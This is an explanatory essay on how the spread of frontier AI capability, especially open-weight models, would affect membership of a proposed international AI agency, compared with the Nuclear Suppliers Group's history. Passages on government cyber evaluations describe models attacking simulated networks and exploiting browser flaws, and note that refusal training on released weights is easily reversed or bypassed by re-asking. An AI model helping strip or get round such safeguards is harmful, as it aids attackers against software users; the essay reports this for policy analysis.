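# How the spread of frontier AI capability would change pressure to enlarge an international AI agency

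## What an AI agency would be and why its membership might grow

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence, inspect compliance or enforce the rules. No such agency exists as of December 2026, though academics, company heads and diplomats have published plans for one or for something close to it. Many of the plans begin with a few states because few are capability leaders, meaning states whose companies or laboratories can build AI systems at or close to the frontier (the level of the most capable systems at a given date). The number of leaders can grow through diffusion, which is the spread of the ability to build or use systems of a given capability to more states and groups. As diffusion proceeds, an agency of the leaders would face more outsiders able to do what it exists to control, and its members would have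 to decide whom to admit and on what terms.

### Three proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency would write safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and data centres comply, and promote research and access to the technology. It would first compare what companies publish with what they promised, then add remote cryptographic checks on chips, and only later send inspectors into data centres. It would not try to stop frontier development. Belfield pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards.

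In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks before it is safe. The coalition would prohibit the largest training runs, monitor smaller ones and restrict some research. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two states, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checking.

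In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls instead for a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their rules for testing models. The coalition would be looser than an agency because each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants like-minded democracies to join first, then less naturally aligned states that are willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world.

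### Different functions need different members

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, sorts them into seven models by function. The most important distinction for membership is between bodies that limit dangerous development, bodies that inspect or certify systems, and bodies that share benefits.

A limit works only if it applies to everyone able to exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. An agency with this function could therefore begin with very few members. It would need the states that can build frontier systems and the suppliers, meaning states that can provide others with controlled models,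 chips or chipmaking equipment. But each time another state became able to build frontier systems, the agency would need to admit it or have some leverage over it as a non-member.

Inspectors need the consent of the state where a data centre is located, whether or not that state leads in AI. The number of states involved depends on what the agency certifies. Belfield's agency would monitor firms and facilities, so it could start with the few states that host the largest ones. Belfield contrasts it with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the international aviation and shipping bodies do. That design would give every state whose companies want to do business under a certificate a reason to join, including many states with no frontier developer.

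If an agency's purpose is to share the benefits of AI, the states with the least AI have the greatest need to join. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that no country should be shut out of developing, testing and using AI in the way it chooses. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency that shares benefits needs some members with chips or money to give, and it can include as many recipients as want to join.

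Belfield would put standards, inspection and benefit-sharing in one organisation, because the IAEA combines them. The benefits would give states without frontier AI a reason to accept inspectors. However, the proposal does not fully address the risk that a large assembly of recipients would vote on rules that constrain only a few members, who might prefer to stay out.

### Building, running and supplying

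"Capable" in AI can mean that a state can build a frontier system, that it can only run one someone else built, or that it controls the chips needed for both.

Building a model means training it, which involves adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over enormous quantities of data. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A data centre for such a run would need tens of millions of high-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which is beyond almost every company in the world. Belfield says explicitly that the scheme depends on this trend. If better algorithms or training across many scattered sites made frontier systems much cheaper, the case for an agency that works through chips would weaken.

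Running a finished model takes far fewer resources than building one. A state's ministries and firms can rent access from the developer, who can cut them off. They can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This requires neither the developer's permission nor the ability to build a successor.

Control of chips is the most concentrated of the three. Belfield (2024) writes that the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms. These steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers control an input that outsiders cannot readily replace. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands can matter a great deal to an AI agency because of its chipmaking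 machines, regardless of how well Dutch companies build models.

These abilities spread at different speeds. A company can publish a model's parameters in an afternoon and give dozens of states the ability to run it, whereas Belfield judged that states under export controls were years if not decades away from an independent chip supply chain. Diffusion would probably affect an agency early if it was mainly concerned with misuse of existing models, but might not affect it for some time if it relied on withholding chips.

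Companies hold most of the capability and can ask for an agency, but only their governments can join one. The nuclear comparison tends to hide this complication. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international AI standards before the UN Security Council and said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic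 CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggest a partial remedy for the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The leading laboratories would take part in the core discussions, as observers if only countries could be members. The possible criteria they list for admitting states include national AI capabilities and "jurisdiction over entities developing state-of-the-art AI". The second criterion would let a government base its claim to a seat on firms that it does not own and may not be able to direct.

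### A founding club or an open door

A founding club is the small group of states that creates an organisation and decides who may join later. The alternative is a body open to all states from the start. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the membership requirements of fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, which were based on shared values, capability, region or simply being a state. They describe a trade-off in which a like-minded group accepts a smaller membership to stay cohesive, while a broad coalition accepts "normative thinness as the price of breadth".

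The main arguments for starting with few members concern how quickly and deeply they can agree. Scher and colleagues limit their council to two states at first because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent, and they expect AI to change quickly enough for that to matter. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, add that states with existing economic and security ties can cooperate most deeply, and that bodies with a wider range of countries have less common ground. They argue that no broader consensus on military uses of AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

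But proposals to start small differ on which states should be founders. Amodei would select them by their political values, which leaves China out, while Scher and colleagues would select them by their power over AI development, which includes China. Belfield sees an advantage in having every frontier state in one forum, since none could then undercut the others on safety. Yet he thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, given the general antagonism, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The choice of founders may affect later enlargement more than their number does, because China, the hardest state for Amodei's group to admit later, would already be a member of Scher and colleagues' group.

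In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) replies to Amodei by arguing for broad membership. A biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whatever their governments' alliances. Verification needs "visibility where the risks actually sit", which may well be outside the group of trusted partners, and states that must comply should have had some part in writing the rules. Ryan concedes that inspection has proved difficult before. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. That is reasonable, but the episode also suggests that wide negotiations are unlikely to produce results quickly, since one powerful participant was able to end this one after ten years.

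In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a much shorter timetable, urging member states at the Security Council to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He said the framework should have independent oversight and rest on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

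Velasco and colleagues propose an intermediate design with two tracks: a core track for states with advanced AI, and another on public benefits that is open to more countries. They would review the criteria for the core track periodically so that it could admit new capability leaders. Kerry and colleagues also favour building coalitions outward from a core, but they oppose a central agency altogether. They prefer a network of overlapping bodies that can adapt and can survive the failure of any one of them. Their argument is stronger for testing standards, where duplication is a nuisance, than for limits on dangerous development, which may be ineffective if they apply in one network but not another.

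### Five pressures

Enlargement pressure is anything that makes members want to admit outsiders or makes outsiders want to join. The proposals include several kinds but usually don't distinguish between them.

Leakage is activity beyond the members' reach that defeats the purpose of their rules. For example, if a town bans fireworks, its residents may buy them in the next town. Belfield describes a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by regulating them lightly, as a tax haven attracts money. Members feel the pressure to enlarge the agency first, because the haven may be content with its position and may have to be paid to change.

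Supplier co-optation means admitting a new supplier so that it restricts its exports instead of undercutting the members. Shopkeepers who have agreed not to sell alcohol to teenagers have good reason to invite the owner of a new liquor shop into the agreement. Here too, the existing members are the ones who first want to enlarge, but the newcomer can bargain because it gives up sales by joining.

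Legitimacy pressure comes from outside the membership, when those whom rules bind or affect demand a part in making them. In Barbados, Guterres said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Members can ignore such a demand until they need something from the people making it. Ryan thinks members will need outsiders' cooperation, and that a system advanced economies design and then present to everyone else is unlikely to win it. Ryan also thinks excluding others would hurt democracies more than other states, since democracies claim authority on democratic grounds.

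Coercion means threatening a state with a loss, such as sanctions or denial of technology, to get it to join or comply. A government that tells its neighbour to sign a border treaty or lose its trade preferences is coercing it. Members apply this pressure to outsiders. Scher and colleagues would first offer benefits, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and turn to sanctions where those failed. The same agreement can reward some states and threaten others. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a state that export controls already cut off would gain a way to buy chips, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which he names as large importers without effective frontier regulation, could lose access they already had.

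Outsiders may also decide to bypass the agency, either by obtaining what it controls without joining or by founding another body. Players whom a tennis club turns away, for example, can use the public courts or start their own club. Political scientists call the founding of rival institutions by dissatisfied states "competitive regime creation", a term Guey and colleagues take from Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. Bypass makes outsiders less eager to join, while the prospect of it can make members more willing to admit them. Once outsiders have bypassed the agency, an offer of membership may be worth little to them.

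These pressures need not rise together. A new chip supplier, for example, increases leakage but reduces the members' power to coerce. It is unclear which pressure would become decisive as more states become capable, and whether a founding club would respond to it before outsiders found a way around the club. No such agency exists to observe, so the evidence has to come from the spread of open-weight models, from nuclear and satellite organisations that faced newcomers, and from the agreements and AI bodies that states and researchers had drafted or founded by 2026. Any conclusion about an AI agency drawn from this evidence is an inference.

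## How fast frontier capability spreads: open-weight models

A state outside an AI agency could reach the leaders' level without repeating all of their work. It could download some of what it needs, buy some, and copy or steal the rest. The time this takes would largely determine how long the founding members controlled something outsiders could not get elsewhere.

### How capability reaches outsiders

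Frontier capability spreads most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Recipients need computers to run the model, but no research staff. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, it would fill about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, but a ministry or a medium-sized company can rent that much. Individuals have to wait for smaller models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

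Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. An ordinary paid account is enough to start, so the stronger model's owner has to detect the copying among a large volume of legitimate use.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that training environments help Chinese companies keep up, and that distillation, a popular explanation, gets too much of the credit. These environments are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, in which software checks the result and the model learns from its successes. The leading US laboratories pay huge sums for new environments, and the companies close behind them buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

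Developers also learn from each other's publications. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the announcement of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, describes the model's architecture and reports an overall gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, which means roughly that the same amount of computation goes two and a half times as far. Competitors can try the same design without paying for the failed experiments that preceded it.

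Improvements like these reduce the computation needed to reach any fixed level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The March 2023 version scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146 and took a fifth as much computation to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps a tenth of the computation, although Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Belfield's chip-based scheme assumes that frontier training stays expensive. It may well stay expensive, but the cost of matching last year's frontier falls quickly.

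Someone could also steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's network or getting an employee's help. If the developer had not yet released the model, the thief would have no lag. Thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so it is hard to know how much theft affects the lags researchers measure.

### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between the first system to reach a capability level and a later, more widely available one that matches it. Researchers estimate it by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the first closed model (one available only through a service its developer controls) with the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable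 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons with different tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber index compiled by Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete.

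| Source | Date | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for models of January to September 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
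| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

Open-weight models lag further behind on tests with unpublished questions. Across 17 benchmarks, around the middle of 2026, they were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, so public scores overstate what the models can do. Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese companies concentrate on benchmarks slightly more than the leading US ones do, but also calls the Chinese models "genuinely strong". The lag on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run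 open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones also depends on the kind of task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

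Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on release day will be lower than an average over several months. Raschka's list of lags at release shows no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Dborin, in *Prediction*, expected an open model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka happened to measure the lag that day and found the best open model three months behind.

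The cyber estimates don't establish a trend either. AISI found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. Barry's figure for October is close to the upper end of AISI's range, but Barry used different tests, so the gap may not have widened between July and October.

How much less an open-weight model can do depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the lag in months. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.3 times as long.

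Kimi K3 shows how large the difference can be. It was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's ability to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so for an average of 20 flaws.

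For some kinds of misuse, though, what a model can do matters more than how far it trails the frontier. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six releases through the flaws, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The fact that a closed model could have done this half a year earlier does not make users without the fixes any safer.

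### Where the developers are

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important releases by year. All the 2023 releases on the list came from Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. In 2024 Meta and China's DeepSeek had two each. Chinese companies made five of the six listed for 2025 (the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss) and all four listed for 2026 up to August. The best US open-weight model at the start of December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

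Open weights therefore spread frontier capability from a few sources to a very large number of recipients. Admitting fifty states whose firms only run these models to the agency would not have stopped any of the releases. Binding China would presumably do more, because Chinese law reaches Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Raschka's figures suggest a limit. Without any Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Amazon's, about six months behind instead of three. Binding China would therefore have gained the agency only roughly three months unless the United States also restrained its own companies. The main source can also change quickly, as China had no model on Lambert's list two years before DeepSeek-R1.

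Neither government had banned releasing open weights by late 2026. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted.

In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict some overseas deployment of models, but companies could still offer access to them through websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that was already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In July, Reuters had reported that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the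 most advanced Chinese models.

These steps suggest that China's government sees its own reasons to hold some technology back. That could make China easier to recruit into an agency that coordinates suppliers. It could also mean that China will restrict technology as it chooses and see no need for an agency.

### Moonshot's restraint

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it had no international obligation to do so. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and environments, while trying to preserve general coding skill. Baptista reported that the company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what the most capable existing models could already do.

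Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released version was still far better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July and which solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

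DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's restraint kept the best open score on that test from rising by about five points, but an attacker could still use DeepSeek's model, which was already public. Each supplier's restraint achieves more when the others show it too, which is the usual argument for a common rule among suppliers.

It is also unclear how voluntary the restraint was. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The company may have acted out of concern about misuse, to pre-empt regulators in China and the United States, or both. If domestic law was the main reason, the case is better evidence of a home government's influence over companies than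 of their goodwill.

Not everyone wants suppliers restrained. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. States that rely on open models for such work would have reason to object if an agency cut off the supply.

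### Could capability concentrate again?

The lags above may understate how far behind outsiders are, because they compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, an open-weight model that matches it three months after it goes on sale is six months behind.

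Staying at the frontier also becomes more expensive even as last year's level becomes cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, though it labels this figure speculative as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months and that most of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest as a question of economics more than of ability, since companies need revenue to keep investing. A developer that gives its weights away has to earn that revenue another way.

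Closed developers may also have an advantage in data, because they can see how customers use their models and could train on that feedback directly. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare. Large amounts of computer code are public, but much of the data needed for these newer tasks is not.

The most important reason to expect concentration is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redaction also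 closes one route by which methods spread.

If the leaders stayed faster than the followers, the lag between them would keep growing. Suppose the followers are four months behind when the leaders double their pace, and the followers keep to the old one. After a year, the followers have made twelve months' progress at the old pace, which puts them eight months' progress beyond where the leaders were when they sped up. The leaders covered that distance in four months, so the lag is now eight months. It would grow by another half a month every month.

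However, followers may speed up, because they can use AI in their own research, including the leaders' public models and open-weight ones. The lag on Raschka's general index had not begun to widen by November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, a shorter lag than that of any earlier flagship he lists. METR's estimate is a good reason to expect a longer lag but not evidence that one has appeared. If the lag did grow, a founding club could probably stay small for longer, because fewer outsiders would have anything close to what its members had.

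### What an agency could still control

Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall the copies. AISI points out that monitoring, filters on requests and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can in principle still work after publication, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At list prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

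An international agency would face the same limits as the developer. It could not cut off a state that already had a copy, and inspectors visiting declared data centres would miss copies running elsewhere. It might have some influence over the largest open-weight models, which need servers that cloud companies in member states often own. But that influence would shrink as smaller models became as capable.

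The agency could still affect models that nobody has published yet. It could require developers in member states to test a model before release, remove dangerous material from its training data as Moonshot did, or keep the weights private. It could also set security standards against theft and have companies share information about suspected distillation. All of these measures depend on authority over the developer, which usually requires the cooperation of its home state.

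The lag could be useful to an agency. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair software before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. An agency could extend that access to hospitals, banks and power companies in non-member states, which would face the same attacks.

Early access would also be an incentive for states to accept the agency's rules, but the short lag before comparable open-weight models appear limits its value. By public estimates, a state outside the agency can download such a model within three to seven months. A government that mainly wants AI for schools or offices could easily wait that long, but one that expects cyberattacks next month could not, so it would have more reason to accept inspectors in exchange for early access.

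## Admitting new suppliers: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Moonshot's restraint with Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved little on its own because attackers could still download DeepSeek's model. Exporters of nuclear technology had a similar problem in the 1970s. A government that set strict conditions on a reactor sale could lose the contract to one that set looser ones. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and agreeing on common conditions.

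The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is much looser than most of the proposed AI agencies. It describes itself as a voluntary association of governments, with no founding treaty, formal secretariat or general budget. Its members apply the agreed guidelines through their own export laws and leave inspections to the IAEA. But they have spent fifty years deciding which new suppliers to admit, and no AI body has a comparable record.

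### The first seven members

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Hibbs (2024) explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had provided their help for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons, had been in force since 1970, but neither India nor France had joined it. Some exporters already met in the Zangger Committee, which listed goods whose sale should lead to IAEA inspections. But the committee's work was based on the NPT, and France would not accept rules tied to the treaty, so US officials wanted a separate group that France could join.

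In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British government archives to reconstruct how the group chose its members. The US State Department wanted few participants, because a small group was more likely to agree, but it needed the principal exporters. It invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The founding members included both superpowers and France, a major exporter that rejected the NPT.

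France's participation limited what the group could do. Before the talks began, France said it would not help create any institution to formalise what the group agreed. It also refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, which would have required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors, including those they built themselves. Britain believed in 1975 that four of the seven governments supported this condition and that two more would accept it if France did.

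The group settled for less. Its guidelines required buyers to promise to protect imports physically and not to use them for nuclear explosions. Sellers had to show restraint in exporting technology for enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for a bomb. Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

### Growing to fifteen

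Britain wanted to add the Netherlands as early as June 1975 because the Dutch were partners in Urenco, a multinational enrichment project. The United States agreed in principle but worried that newcomers would restart the negotiations unless the group published its guidelines first. It also worried that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT parties, which would have antagonised France.

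In November 1975, the members agreed to consider states that had asked to join, actual or potential suppliers, and states likely to share the group's aims. They invited Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. In June 1976 they also invited Poland and Switzerland, though Switzerland waited until it had ratified the NPT. When the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, fifteen governments had accepted them.

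The members kept out some obvious candidates. They considered Australia, which could supply uranium, but feared that inviting it would oblige them to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. The United States hesitated over Brazil partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to learn about its private talks with the Brazilians. The group also discussed inviting developing countries that bought nuclear technology, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision.

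The worry that admitting Australia would mean admitting every state with a similar claim turned out to be exaggerated. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, Australia joined in 1978 and South Africa in 1995, while Niger and Gabon are still outside. In 2024 South Africa described itself in the group's *Chair's Corner* as the only African member. An AI agency might likewise hesitate to admit a state for its data centres or minerals if a dozen others could make the same claim. This is an inference, but the Australian case suggests that a club can admit one such state without admitting them all.

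### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The full group met on 20–21 September 1977 and not again until March 1991. Stewart attributes the pause mainly to France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards and to a change in US priorities. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping reprocessing. His administration started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to persuade other states that reprocessing was unnecessary. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had put off the dispute over safeguards indefinitely.

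France also argued that another meeting would anger developing countries, which already suspected the suppliers of conspiring against them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. This legitimacy pressure gave the members a reason to stop meeting, but it didn't lead them to admit their critics.

Nye thought enlargement could even help end the talks. He told the British that if the group expanded and published its guidelines, France could say the work was finished and resist further meetings.

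Eleven more states, from Finland in 1980 to Romania in 1990, adhered to the 1978 guidelines while the group was dormant and nobody was regularly revising them. By the end of 1990, the group had 26 members.

### Pakistan's purchases

Pakistan exploited one of the gaps in those rules. The engineer A. Q. Khan gave the country Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and took charge of its enrichment programme in 1975. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms. It concentrated on dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses, because the guidelines covered only items specially designed for nuclear work.

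One such item was the inverter, a device that controls the frequency of an electricity supply. Inverters are common in lifts and factory machines, but some high-frequency models can drive centrifuges. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. The NSG had touched on dual-use goods but had not seriously discussed controlling them, and it soon stopped meeting.

Britain had to act largely alone. It asked other manufacturers to refuse Pakistan's orders and moved in 1978 to restrict its own exports, although a trade official worried about the effect on ordinary business. It then approached other governments one at a time. Some eventually introduced controls, but these left gaps. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

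In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee rather than in the NSG. It argued that the committee had more members, drew its authority from a treaty and was less open to the charge that the nuclear "haves" were discriminating against everyone else. But the committee's mandate covered only specially designed goods.

The NSG adopted dual-use controls in April 1992, sixteen years after Britain had learned of Pakistan's interest in inverters. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had also relied on dual-use imports, gave governments a strong reason to act. A working group drafted the arrangements in four meetings over nine months, which suggests that the technical details were not the main obstacle by then.

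Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have become a key forum for controlling these goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but Britain also had reasons to avoid the group. It feared the Soviet Union would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer, and it knew France preferred informal approaches. Regular meetings might have shortened the delay without ending Pakistan's programme.

The leakage came from goods that the members' rules did not cover, so a larger membership would not have solved the problem either. Britain believed that firms in the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland were making suitable inverters, and all five countries were already in the group.

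An AI agency would have far less time to close such a gap. Open-weight models follow closed ones within months, so if an agency stopped revising its rules during a dispute over membership, they would probably be obsolete within a year or two. This is an inference from two very different technologies, since copying a model does not take the factories and years of work that a centrifuge programme needs.

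### How long new suppliers waited

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) identifies several states that could supply nuclear technology long before they joined the group. A 1978 British list of possible inverter makers, which Stewart reproduces, adds others. The table compares the date by which each state could supply with the year it joined. For states that could already supply by 1975, the wait is counted from that year, because there was no group to join earlier.

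| State | Evidence that it could supply | Entry | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Able to build its own nuclear plants by the early 1950s | 1978 | 3 years |
| Italy | In the nuclear market by the mid-1970s | 1978 | 3 years |
| Spain | Able to make inverters by 1978 | 1988 | 10 years |
| Norway | Able to build its own nuclear plants by the early 1950s | 1989 | 14 years |
| Austria | Probably able to make inverters by 1978 | 1991 | 13 years |
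| South Africa | In the nuclear market by the mid-1970s | 1995 | 20 years |
| South Korea | Able to make inverters by 1978 | 1995 | 17 years |
| Brazil | Able to make inverters by 1978 | 1996 | 18 years |
| China | In the nuclear market by the mid-1970s | 2004 | 29 years |
| India | Able to make inverters by 1978 | Still outside | 48 years so far |
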